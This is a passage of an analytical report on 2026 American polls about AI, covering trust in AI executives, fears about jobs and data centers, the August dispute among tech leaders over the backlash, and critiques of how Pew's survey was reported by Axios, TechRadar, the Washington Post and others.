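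In the summer, 58% of all adults and 69% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had similarly found in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic.

But young adults were less worried about their own jobs than about employment in general. In the spring wave, 29% of under-30s were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI, and 58% were not. Among people aged 30 to 49, 44% were worried. This may partly be because the question was about losing work, not failing to find it.

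Annenberg also found more optimism about AI among frequent users than among non-users, which complicates the idea that familiarity breeds distrust. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used it at all, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Some of that difference must be because people who like AI use it more.

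Opposition to new data centers near people's homes did rise between the waves, from 49% to 61% overall and to 70% among people under 30. Neither wave included a question about technology companies or their leaders.

### The CNBC and Generation Lab poll

For trust in AI leaders, the coverage relied on a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Respondents marked whether they trusted each of nine people.

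The distrust figures below come from Wilkins and from TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, and the trust figures come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

| Leader | Company | Don't trust (%) | Trust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Karp | Palantir (chief executive) | 81 | 19 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (chairman) | 79 | 21 |
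| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 75 | 24 |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | 75 | 26 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 71 | 29 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 70 | 30 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | about 70 | 26 to 29 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 69 | 31 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 65 | 35 |

TechSpot gave no number for Huang but ranked him between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* put distrust of Altman at about 75%, which is probably a mistake, since 31% trusted him and distrust could therefore be at most 69%. The same subtraction suggests that distrust of Amodei was nearer 76%. That would make The News International's opening sentence, which said "more than three in four", consistent with the 75% in its headline, if the headline figure was approximate.

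These sums also show the poll's main weakness, which is that the published results have no category for people who had never heard of the person or had no opinion. Trust and distrust add up to exactly 100 in six of the eight complete rows, and they miss by one point in the other two, as rounding would produce. Either the poll did not offer that answer or someone removed those respondents before calculating the percentages. None of the four reports mentions them, and the published figures don't show how many young Americans know who Alex Karp is.

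Someone who has never heard of a chief executive and has to pick one of two answers may well choose "don't trust", because they have no reason to trust a stranger with AI. The results then don't distinguish that person from someone who has followed the executive for years and disapproves. Pew's question about companies offered more than two answers. In 2024, 24% said they had "some" confidence and 8% were not sure, and a yes-or-no question would have made all of them choose yes or no.

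Unfamiliarity could explain part of the ranking. Amodei did worse than Altman and is probably less well known, since 61% of 18-to-34-year-olds in a separate Generation Lab poll for Axios had used ChatGPT in the past month and 20% had used Claude. But Nadella did best, and he is not a celebrity. Karp and Thiel may have come last because of Palantir's work. TechSpot notes that the company has helped immigration authorities find people to deport and has supplied targeting systems to the Pentagon.

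In the same poll, 45% of respondents said AI would hurt their careers and 10% said it would help. Six in ten wanted data center construction to slow down, and only 8% thought AI should go unregulated. Nearly 80% also had a negative view of the US economy, and half thought it would get worse. Without trust ratings for other leaders, such as senators or the heads of banks, it is impossible to tell whether young Americans especially distrust AI leaders or now distrust almost anyone in charge.

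Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, leaned toward the broader explanation when he discussed the poll with Axios. He said that young people were "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and that AI was an easy thing to blame (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*).

That Axios poll is easy to confuse with CNBC's. Generation Lab conducted both among people aged 18 to 34, with samples of almost the same size, and the results came out on the same day. For the Axios poll, it interviewed 1,075 people between 29 July and 4 August, with a stated margin of error of 3 points. Of those respondents, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, which fits poorly with the talk of hatred.

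### TechRadar's report of 14 August

TechRadar covered the CNBC poll the day after it appeared. Its article gave the sample size and age range, named all nine leaders, and correctly put Karp at the bottom and Nadella at the top. Its full headline said young people increasingly distrusted both AI and "the billionaires that keep telling us we should all love AI".

The word "increasingly" implies a trend, but TechRadar gave no earlier figure for comparison. The article said the reasons for the distrust were "fairly clear to spot" and cited the 45% who feared for their careers. That is a reasonable guess, but TechRadar did not support it by showing that the people worried about their careers were also the ones who distrusted the leaders. Further down, the article called the 18-to-34-year-olds simply "Americans" and described the 60% who wanted slower data center construction as "nearly two-thirds".

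TechRadar's report, like the other three, did not say how Generation Lab recruited its respondents. Even if they were volunteers, a majority would still distrust Nadella after allowing for an error of 11 points, the average Pew found for young adults in opt-in panels. The lack of a "don't know" option is a more serious problem.

### Combining these polls with Pew's August figures

The 2024 expert survey used the same wording as the August release for both of its questions. The safest comparison is still between experts and the public in the same year. In 2024, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Comparing the experts' 39% with the public's 71% from 2026 would make the gap look wider, but nobody knows what experts would have said in 2026.

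Journalists can fairly cite Pew's February survey alongside the August one because both used the same panel and the same definition of young adults. 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, and four months earlier, 59% had little or no confidence in AI companies. The published totals don't show whether these were largely the same people. Annenberg's figures support Pew's on the direction of opinion and on young people's pessimism, but its questions covered 10 years instead of 20 and asked about a "negative" effect on employment, which could mean worse jobs as well as fewer.

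An article can cite both CNBC's poll and Pew's as long as it makes clear that they are different polls of different groups. The difference in age ranges is the smaller problem, because people aged 30 to 34 make up roughly three in ten of an 18-to-34 sample, and Pew found nearly as much concern among people in their 30s and 40s as among those under 30. CNBC's poll included nobody over 34, so it can't show how much Americans in general distrust Altman or Amodei. It also can't show that distrust of these men made people concerned about AI.

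In its story on Pew's survey, Axios also cited a poll in which 27% of 18-to-34-year-olds believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. This figure also needs careful reading, because only 3% meant themselves. The other 24% were thinking of someone else, and many people can know the same laid-off worker.

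## The dispute among technology leaders over why the public dislikes AI

Technology leaders spent the first half of August 2026 arguing about AI's bad reputation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, posted a long essay on 10 August. The investor Gavin Baker then blamed Dario Amodei's warnings for helping to turn Americans against data centers, and Amodei replied on 15 August. They could not have been responding to the survey, which Pew released on 18 August, and their August statements could not have affected its results because Pew finished interviewing on 28 June. Journalists at WIRED had connected the argument to the survey by 21 August, and Futurism did so on 24 August.

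### Zuckerberg's essay

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, about 6,500 words long and signed by Zuckerberg, came out during a publicity campaign. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) had reported on 23 July that Meta was paying to spread a hopeful message about AI, partly through a video ad with the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers". Zuckerberg made a shorter version of his argument in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, and the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarized it.

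Zuckerberg's main promise is "personal superintelligence", AI with abilities beyond any human's that each person could direct. Everyone would have an agent, a program that works for them day and night on their health, career, finances and hobbies. He writes that his own agent monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Meta would give free versions to billions of people, auction extra computing power, and add a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information.

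He is close to Bezos on jobs, predicting that employment will grow over time. He describes a race between how fast AI automates work and how fast it helps people do new kinds of work. If people keep up, he expects them to learn new skills before their current jobs change. If competing labs that concentrate on automating office work get ahead, he warns of "a much harder transition".

Zuckerberg also gives an economic reason for optimism. He says computing power is limited, so if AI can invent very valuable things, it makes more sense to use it for that than to replace existing workers. This argument holds as long as demand from inventors keeps the price of computing power above what a company would save in wages. If computing power becomes cheap, companies can afford to do both. Zuckerberg says recent statistics suggest that people's abilities may keep pace with automation, but he doesn't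 identify them.

Journalists most often quoted his complaint that many people developing AI talk about it in a way "so filled with doom". He says he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He names nobody, but Platformer compared the complaint with Amodei's January essay and a 2015 statement in which Altman said superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

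Zuckerberg objects to people using these warnings to justify putting AI in a few hands. He does not blame the warnings for the public's mood, and he never mentions polls. He also discusses many dangers himself, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, government surveillance and losing control of AI. His answer to most of them is to spread the technology widely enough that people and institutions can keep each other in check.

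He comes closest to explaining public opposition in a passage on data centers, where he writes that communities are more supportive when a company invests in them for the long term than when speculators build and reinvest little. His example is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where teachers received a $50,000 bonus this year because of tax revenue from Meta's investment. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press told Meta's leaders to "stop talking to AI" and listen to people who want fewer data centers.

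### Baker's charge and Amodei's reply

Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, started with a different complaint on All-In, a podcast that the investor David Sacks co-hosts. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* traces the debate to this secondhand remark.

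Baker also argued, on the podcast and on X, that Amodei's warnings had helped cause the AI backlash, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* reported. Zhitongcaijing's *Anthropic CEO Rejects "Pessimistic Remarks Trigger AI Backlash"* (2026) adds that Baker was thinking of data centers in particular and blamed the warnings only "to a certain extent".

Sacks, whom Fortune (2026) describes as President Trump's former AI czar, made a similar charge. *美国年轻人为何越来越讨厌AI？* ("Why do young Americans increasingly dislike AI?"), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), reports that he said some of Anthropic's messages had made public fear worse. Both men were also arguing with Amodei over regulation. Baker claimed that Amodei had "lost the argument", and Sacks accused him of wanting a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. This gave them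 a reason to want his warnings discredited, but they could still be right about how the warnings affected the public.

Amodei, who rarely posts on social media, answered both complaints at length. On regulation, he wrote that AI tends to concentrate power with or without rules, because models improve as companies spend more on building them, but that the right rules could limit the power of the biggest companies, including his own. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that he endorsed a regulator like FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry supervises its own brokers.

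He agreed that the public views AI negatively but did not think that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the primary cause. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought this distrust went back decades and that AI was only its latest target.

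Some people had urged Anthropic to run an upbeat marketing campaign. Amodei thought it would fail, because the promise that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, and that his critics should make that point instead of arguing about messaging.

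*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) covers the rest of the post, in which Amodei said his essays gave equal room to benefits and risks, but people who cut his interviews into short clips made him sound gloomier to attract clicks. He reported "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine. Until there were real achievements, he said, he would avoid empty promises and be honest about the dangers. He believed this was no worse for public trust than ignoring the dangers, and possibly better.

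The two men disagreed less than the coverage suggested. Baker thought the warnings had contributed to the backlash, while Amodei denied that they were the main cause, and both claims can be true.

Gioino (2026) sided with Baker, at least about the communication, in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* on 25 August. She argued from the history of airline marketing that Amodei's constant talk of safety was itself a problem. This contradicts Amodei's view that honesty about risk does not harm trust.

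### WIRED and Futurism

WIRED disagreed with both Baker's explanation and Amodei's. According to ifeng Tech's summary, WIRED argued that the backlash came mainly from changes AI was already making to jobs, education, the rights of artists and writers, and the places where companies build data centers. It cited surveys in which Americans worried that AI would weaken students' critical thinking and make it harder for young people to form meaningful relationships. People also thought companies should pay creators whose work they used to train AI.

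According to ifeng Tech, WIRED attributed the public's dislike of AI partly to fear of how the changes would turn out, so its explanation covers expectations as well as experience. The two are worth separating, because a parent who fears that chatbots will stop a child from learning to think is making a prediction, perhaps a good one, while a freelance illustrator who has lost clients to an image generator has already been harmed.

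WIRED also reported that employees at AI companies were hearing from family and friends about the hostility, while their leaders had not properly addressed the changes behind it. Some of the investors and executives it contacted worried that the industry was underestimating how much public hostility could slow adoption of its products.

Wilkins (2026) built on WIRED's article in a much harsher piece for Futurism, *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*. He wrote that executives were trying to talk their way out of a backlash against real intrusions into people's lives, such as AI-generated junk and data centers that are nearly impossible to live beside. He cited a report that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had "ripped into" an employee as evidence that Zuckerberg's optimism did not match the company's behavior.

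Wilkins's criticism fits Zuckerberg, who was running a paid optimism campaign, far better than it fits Amodei. Wilkins wrote that AI billionaires saw the backlash as a trust problem they could fix with "a little razzle-dazzle". Amodei had used the word "trust" to argue almost the opposite. Wilkins also described Zuckerberg as attacking anyone who criticized the industry's positive vision, but the "doom" passage is about people who develop AI.

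### Five explanations and the age trends

Each side had an explanation that leads to different expectations about the polls.

| Explanation | Who offered it | What we would expect if it were the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frightening warnings | Baker, Sacks | Concern rises after prominent warnings |
| Poor communication | Some in the industry, Gioino | Better messages change people's minds |
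| General distrust | Amodei | Concern follows distrust of companies and government |
| Missing benefits | Amodei | Concern falls once AI gives people something they value |
| Real harms | WIRED, Wilkins | Concern rises most among the people AI has affected |

Pew's age trends are hard for all five explanations to account for. Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose sharply among people under 30 and fell among those aged 50 to 64, and a cause that affects everyone in the same way can't explain both changes.

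The timing of the rise in concern does not fit well with the idea that warnings about AI caused it. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs on 28 May 2025, and Pew ran its 2025 survey that June, when few people would have had time to absorb it. Concern among young adults had already risen 8 points since the previous summer. It rose another 8 points over the following year, when the forecast was widely known. Each change has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the figures could hide a moderate acceleration, but they show no sign of one.

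Warnings are a more plausible explanation for the rise in concern in 2023. Concern jumped in every age group between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, left Google that May to speak about its dangers. But ChatGPT had come out only months before, so using it or reading about it could have made people worried.

Warnings about entry-level jobs should frighten young people more than older people, but there is no obvious reason why warnings about human extinction would. On the day Pew released the survey, Axios wrote that alarming headlines and predictions of mass job loss were "clearly influencing" the public mood. That is plausible, but Pew did not ask people where their concern came from.

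Distrust that goes back decades can explain why concern is high, but not why it has risen among young people in the last two years, unless their distrust also grew over that period. Pew found no change in overall confidence in AI companies between August 2024 and February 2026, though a national total can hide opposite changes among age groups, as it did for concern.

The benefits missing now were also missing in 2021, when young adults were the age group most excited about AI. Perhaps they expected a lot and were disappointed. Pew Research Center's figures are partly consistent with this. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11%, which accounts for half of the 16-point rise in concern. The other half came from a fall in the share who were equally excited and concerned.

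Among people aged 50 to 64, excitement rose only from 7% to 8% between 2023 and 2026, so nearly all of the fall in concern was a shift toward mixed feelings. If AI had started giving this group large benefits, more of them would probably have become excited.

The argument that people dislike AI because of real harms best fits the young, many of whom are still studying or looking for their first jobs. Axios noted that unemployment among college graduates under 29 had risen from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022. It also listed other possible reasons for the weak hiring, including remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff. People hurt by a bad job market can blame AI whether or not AI caused it.

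None of the five explains why people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned. The participants in the August argument were trying to explain a backlash, so they had no reason to consider a group whose concern was falling. One possibility is that people late in their careers feared in 2023 that they would lose their jobs, and then kept them. That would fit the shift toward mixed feelings, but Pew's two questions can't confirm it.

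### What message tests found

The idea that the industry has communicated badly is easier to test. In a typical message test, pollsters randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different argument or none, and then compare their answers. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the argument.

WIRED cited a message test by the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, as evidence against the view that the public dislikes AI because of poor communication. According to ifeng Tech's summary, giving people different messages about AI did not noticeably change their views of its effect on society. The summary omits the number of respondents, the text of the messages and the size of any change, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence is.

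Sample size matters a lot when the result is "no noticeable change". If two groups have *n* people each, and about half of each group gives a particular answer, the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*)

AIgazine reported that an earlier Searchlight survey, in August 2025, had 2,301 respondents. Splitting that sample into four groups would leave about 575 people in each, with a margin of error of 5.8 points when comparing two groups. Such a test could easily miss a 4-point shift, which would be a good result for a national advertising campaign. Reading a message once in a survey is also very different from hearing it for three years.

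A failure to change opinion could also count against Baker's charge, but only if Searchlight's messages included frightening ones. If those had no effect either, it would be harder to argue that Amodei's warnings did much.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a direct test of frightening messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. So Amodei's statements about entry-level work probably stirred people up more than his scenarios of catastrophe, if either did.

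Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing Baker's claim. In its first round of focus groups, the firm tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, and the messages were about catastrophes, not jobs. Still, if explicitly citing Amodei's warnings does little to persuade conservatives, those warnings are unlikely to be why conservatives would oppose a data center.

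Other evidence suggests that messages can work on narrower subjects. The Rainey Center read voters a statement saying that modern data centers recycle their cooling water, sometimes for up to 10 years. Afterwards, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% said they had become less so. But asking people whether a favorable statement has made them more supportive invites them to say yes, and in a real dispute they would also hear the other side. The result is compatible with Searchlight's, because someone can accept a fact about water and still think AI is bad for society.

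Changing the proposal may matter more than changing how a company describes it. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. In the poll, 57% wanted to keep out a local data center that came with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when safety guardrails were attached. Amodei's point about trust is relevant here, because respondents might not believe the guardrails would work if a company promised them.

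### Whether warnings turned people against data centers

Baker's claim was about data centers, so Pew's concern figures are only indirect evidence for or against it. Opposition to data centers grew much faster than concern about AI. Heatmap polling reported by Futurism found that 42% of Americans opposed a data center near their home in September 2025, 51% in February 2026 and at least 70% by early June. In May, Gallup found that 71% opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Platformer, which cited the Gallup figures, also reported that opponents had delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year.

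Amodei published his darkest essay in January, shortly before the steepest part of this rise, so it could have had some influence. Earlier warnings had no such effect. Fortune (2026) pointed out in September that data centers were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, and that organized opposition barely existed a year later when the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Fortune argued that an existing backlash gives warnings an audience, which would mean the warnings benefited from public anger more than they caused it.

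The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* provides the best evidence against Baker. Opposition to local data centers rose sharply between the center's two 2026 surveys, while views of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. If Amodei had turned people against data centers by making them afraid of AI, their views of AI should have become more negative too.

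People also give different reasons from the ones Amodei talks about. Texas Scorecard reported that 65% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data center in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use.

But Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that only a small fraction of data center opponents live near one, according to polling by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. This weakens the claim that people are reacting to what they see in their own towns, although a household far from any data center can still worry about its electricity bill. Axios took the result as a sign that data centers had become a stand-in for anger about AI in general. If so, warnings about AI could have added to that anger before building plans gave people something local to oppose. Annenberg's two survey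 waves, a few months apart, can't rule that out.

### Explanations that can be true together

Most of the five explanations can be true at once. Someone who already distrusts technology companies is more likely to believe that AI is behind a round of layoffs, and less likely to believe advertising to the contrary. A graduate who has heard Amodei's forecast may blame AI for a job rejection that had some other cause. Amodei and WIRED also agree that public relations will not fix the problem.

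Baker and Gioino directly disagree with Amodei on a narrower point. They think honest warnings damage trust, and he thinks they don't. Researchers could test this by showing one group a real warning from Amodei and another a reassuring statement, then asking both groups weeks later what they think of Anthropic, AI and data centers. To separate the effects of warnings from the effects of actual harms, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years and record what they had heard, whether they had lost work and how their views changed.

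Amodei's claim about benefits is the hardest to test, because AI has not cured cancer. Researchers could start with smaller benefits, comparing people's attitudes before and after AI helps them with something important, such as getting a correct diagnosis, to see whether they become less concerned about AI in general or just more grateful for that one use.

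## How the Washington Post, TechRadar and the US press reported the survey

Most American reports of the survey got Pew's main figures right but were less reliable about what the figures meant. Some described a flat national trend as a steep rise, and others treated people's expectations about jobs as the proven cause of their concern.

Axios and the Washington Post covered the survey on the day Pew released it, Tuesday 18 August. PULSE's *Young Americans really hate AI. These two charts show how much* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks how fast stories spread, evidently keeps the Post's headline. Modern Action's *Survey Reveals Young Americans' Skepticism Toward AI* (2026), a brief dated 18 August, names the Post as its only source. A week later, Сизов (2026) published *Молоді американці ненавидять штучний інтелект* ("Young Americans hate artificial intelligence"), a Ukrainian version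 of the Post's article with the original picture and two charts.

The Chinese news site 观察者网 also covered Bloomberg's story. Its *首次过半* (2026) ("More than half for the first time") dates the story to 19 August and summarizes the same account that Carrier Management, an insurance publication, printed on 27 August, so Carrier Management was probably running Bloomberg's text. TechRadar's article and TechSpot's *Pew survey* also appeared on 19 August, followed by Futurism's article on 21 August and Retail Customer Experience's *More than half of young consumers wary of AI* (2026) on 28 August.

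| Outlet | Date in August | Headline or opening words | Leading figure | Main explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios | 18 | AI optimism fades among young adults | 55% of under-30s | Alarming headlines and predictions about jobs |
| Washington Post, from Сизов | 18 | Young Americans really hate AI. These two charts show how much | 52% of adults | Benefits that have not arrived, citing Amodei |
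| Bloomberg, from Carrier Management | 19 | "The youngest members of the U.S. workforce are increasingly skeptical" | Majority of under-30s | Threat to junior jobs |
| TechRadar | 19 | Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life | More than half of adults | Fear of losing jobs |
| TechSpot | 19 | Pew survey: 52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI | 52% of adults | Job loss as "a leading worry" |
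| Futurism, by Tangermann | 21 | The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly | 52% of adults | The industry's messages and AI's effects |
| Retail Customer Experience | 28 | More than half of young consumers wary of AI | More than half of young adults | None |

### TechRadar and the executives' reassurances

Benedict Collins of TechRadar devoted roughly half of his report to Pew's figures and half to technology leaders' attempts to reassure the public. He covered statements by Altman, Huang and Bezos, then Zuckerberg's August essay, which he called a "near-incomprehensible tirade". He wrote that technology leaders were doing their best to soothe fears about jobs, "although it hasn't been very effective".

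Pew's figures don't show whether he was right. Pew asked its question about jobs in August 2024 and again in June 2026. Huang, Altman and Bezos made their statements in the last four weeks of those 22 months, so the whole rise from 64% to 71% could have happened before any of them spoke. Zuckerberg's essay came after the survey.

Pew also didn't ask whether people had heard these statements. If the statements had persuaded two people in every hundred, Pew would have reported 71% instead of the 73% it would otherwise have found, and Collins would have written the same article.

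A better test would compare a survey taken shortly before the statements with one taken shortly after. The two Annenberg surveys come closest, because the first ended in March and the second began in mid-June. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed between them, so there is no sign that the reassurances won over many people. But that question was about AI's effect in general, not about jobs, and the second survey began the day before Bezos spoke in Paris. Collins may well have been right, but Pew's survey doesn't show it.

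Some of his criticism doesn't depend on polling. He asked which industries Bezos's new jobs would be in and answered that no one knows. That is fair, since Bezos hadn't said. His joke that Zuckerberg wanted to benefit mankind "so long as that mankind is American" is less fair to an essay that promised free AI agents to billions of people. He also called Bezos the chief executive of Amazon, a job Bezos gave up in 2021.

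Collins made one clear mistake with Pew's numbers. He wrote that 63% of under-30s in 2024 expected fewer jobs, but the figure in McClain and Park's table is 61%. The same table gives 63% for people over 65 in 2026, so he may have read the wrong cell. As a result, he understated the rise among young adults as 10 points instead of 12.

### The Washington Post on leaders without an answer

The Post focused more on how powerful people were handling public opinion than on jobs. According to Сизов's Ukrainian version, AI executives and their supporters, including President Trump, constantly talk about Americans' increasingly negative view of the technology but have found no clear way to respond. The article's example is Amodei's X post from the previous weekend, which included a line about curing cancer.

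This claim is about what leaders say and do, so no survey could establish it. Events in the previous few weeks mostly support it. Meta was paying for an optimism campaign while Amodei was arguing that such campaigns fail, so the industry disagreed about how to respond. The evidence about Trump is weaker. The Ukrainian version doesn't quote him, and its link on the public's worsening mood leads to a February 2023 Post article about AI polls.

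Amodei did have an answer, which was to deliver the benefits, though nobody can do that on demand. The article also accurately reports that he attributed the public's hostility partly to the lack of benefits, but it omits the distrust of companies and governments that he put first.

The article's opening is harder to defend because it presents the survey as confirming Americans' opinion that AI is a negative force for humanity. The August survey had no question about whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The opening may not be exactly what the Post wrote, since the Ukrainian text looks like a hasty translation. It says Gallup's "questionnaires" found things, where the original surely said pollsters.

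Pew had asked something much closer in February. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* gives these answers about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years:

| Age | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Not sure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 40 | 16 | 13 |
| 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 8 |
| 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 12 |
| 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 12 |
| 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 21 |

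Most of the remaining people expected equal good and bad effects. A negative view was the most common in every age group, but it was not a majority in any of them, including the young. The Post's opening suggested a higher number.

Modern Action's brief, which drew on the Post's report, strayed further from the data. It said that young Americans "largely doubt the positive contributions of AI", but Pew's August questions were about feelings and the number of jobs. The brief gave no figures that might have led readers to question the claim.

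### How much concern has risen

Tangermann wrote that skepticism about AI was "skyrocketing" and called the 52% "staggering", comparing it with 37% in 2021. Both figures are correct, but the national figure had already reached 52% in 2023, so it showed no net increase over the following three years.

The change in the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI depends heavily on the starting year. The table shows this change, in percentage points, from each earlier survey to June 2026.

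| Change since | All adults | Under 30 | 50–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | +15 | +24 | +6 |
| 2022 | +14 | +26 | +4 |
| 2023 | 0 | +13 | −12 |
| 2024 | +1 | +16 | −9 |
| 2025 | +2 | +8 | −5 |

Axios, TechRadar, TechSpot and Futurism all compared the new figure with Pew's 2021 result, while the Washington Post used the one from late 2022. ChatGPT had been available for only about two weeks when Pew ran the 2022 survey, so the Post's comparison has the advantage of covering the period in which most people first encountered a chatbot. But nearly all of the increase came in the first eight months, and a reader who sees only 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2026 will probably imagine a steady climb.

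Pew is partly responsible. McClain and Park put the comparison with 2021 in bold and opened by calling Americans "increasingly worried" over the years. But they also explained that, for people aged 30 and over, the rise came mainly in the first two years, and their first table included the 2023 figure. The articles by Axios, TechRadar and TechSpot included neither the explanation nor the figure.

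Axios ended by saying that Americans were "warier about the technology than ever". That is true of young adults, but for the country as a whole it depends on a one-point change. The share more excited than concerned was 9%, the lowest Pew has recorded, compared with 10% in both 2023 and 2025. By the usual formula, the margin of error on that change is about 1.4 points, so chance could explain it.

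Retail Customer Experience, in an article about young people, mixed their results with those for all adults. It reported that more than half of young adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, with 9% more excited and 37% feeling both equally. Those three percentages are for adults of all ages. Among young adults, 31% were more concerned than excited in 2021, and 11% were more excited in 2026. The article therefore understated the rise in concern among young people.

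If the text in Carrier Management is Bloomberg's, Bloomberg mistakenly reported that people who are well established at work were "increasingly positive about AI", and took this as support for theories that the technology favors experienced workers. People aged 50 to 64 had become less concerned, but they had moved toward mixed feelings rather than excitement. Among people aged 30 to 49, who are also well established at work, concern rose 3 points in the past year and excitement fell 3.

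Another problem for the theory about experience is that people aged 50 to 64 were about as likely as the young to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The older group may think their own jobs are safe, but Pew didn't ask about that.

Bloomberg noted that concern had fallen among some older people. Axios printed the current figure for every age group, including the 47% for people aged 50 to 64, but didn't mention that this figure had fallen. TechRadar, TechSpot and the Ukrainian version of the Post's article left out the group's decline. It was probably the survey's most surprising result, and it fits badly into a story about a growing backlash.

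### From "concerned" to "hate"

Pew's respondents said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI. The Post wrote in its headline that they "really hate AI". Tangermann quoted Pew's phrase exactly in a subheading, but wrote below it that young people had become "more fearful than excited". TechRadar wrote of people "fearing" that AI would lead to fewer jobs, although Pew had asked only whether they thought it would.

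Some of this loose wording began at Pew. McClain and Park used "wary", "worried" and "skepticism" to describe the answers to the first question, and introduced the second by writing that "worry over job loss" was rising. The 71%, however, is the share of respondents who predicted job losses. Most of them probably are worried, but a retired person can expect fewer jobs without worrying about it, and someone who hopes for a shorter working week might even be pleased.

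"Wary" fairly describes someone who is more concerned than excited, but "hate" and "fearful" describe much stronger feelings. A person can use a chatbot every day, worry about its effect on schools, and truthfully say they are more concerned than excited.

The word "negative" is harder to judge, but the evidence supports reporters who write that Americans lean negative on AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five high-quality surveys for the website Our World in Data and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. He counted Pew's "more concerned than excited" as a negative view.

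But Roser also found that the size of the lean depends on the answers people can choose from. When a survey offers a middle option, many people take it, and fewer report a positive view. Only 9% reported a positive view in both Pew's survey and Gallup's. If Pew had removed its middle option and the 37% who chose it had split evenly, about 71% would have been counted as concerned and 28% as excited, three times as many as before. The headlines about concern would have been much more dramatic, even though people's opinions were the same.

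That makes the 37% important for understanding the 52%, and TechSpot deserves credit for including it. Its reporter, Shawn Knight, also used Pew's wording in the headline, which was the most accurate of the seven. Axios mentioned that a third of young adults were equally concerned and excited. Collins, Bloomberg's reporters and the Ukrainian version of the Post's article all left the middle answer out of their text. Their readers could easily have assumed that everyone outside the 52% was happy about AI.

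### Job fears as the proven cause

Pew reported on the same page that concern about AI had risen and that more people expected job losses. The two increases alone don't show that one caused the other, but several writers concluded that it did.

SmarterX, an AI education company, gave the most direct explanation, opening its article with "Young Americans are souring on AI, and job insecurity is the reason." It credited Axios with reporting the survey, but Axios had not named job insecurity as the single reason and had pointed out in a "reality check" that AI job losses happen far less often than people think.

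TechRadar called job replacement "the biggest fear for most people" and the main concern of a majority of those over 65. Pew found that 63% of over-65s expected fewer jobs, but that doesn't show whether they worried about jobs more than other things they might worry about, such as scams, privacy or their grandchildren's schooling. Collins himself began with two other worries, AI systems that escape from testing and deepfakes of women and children.

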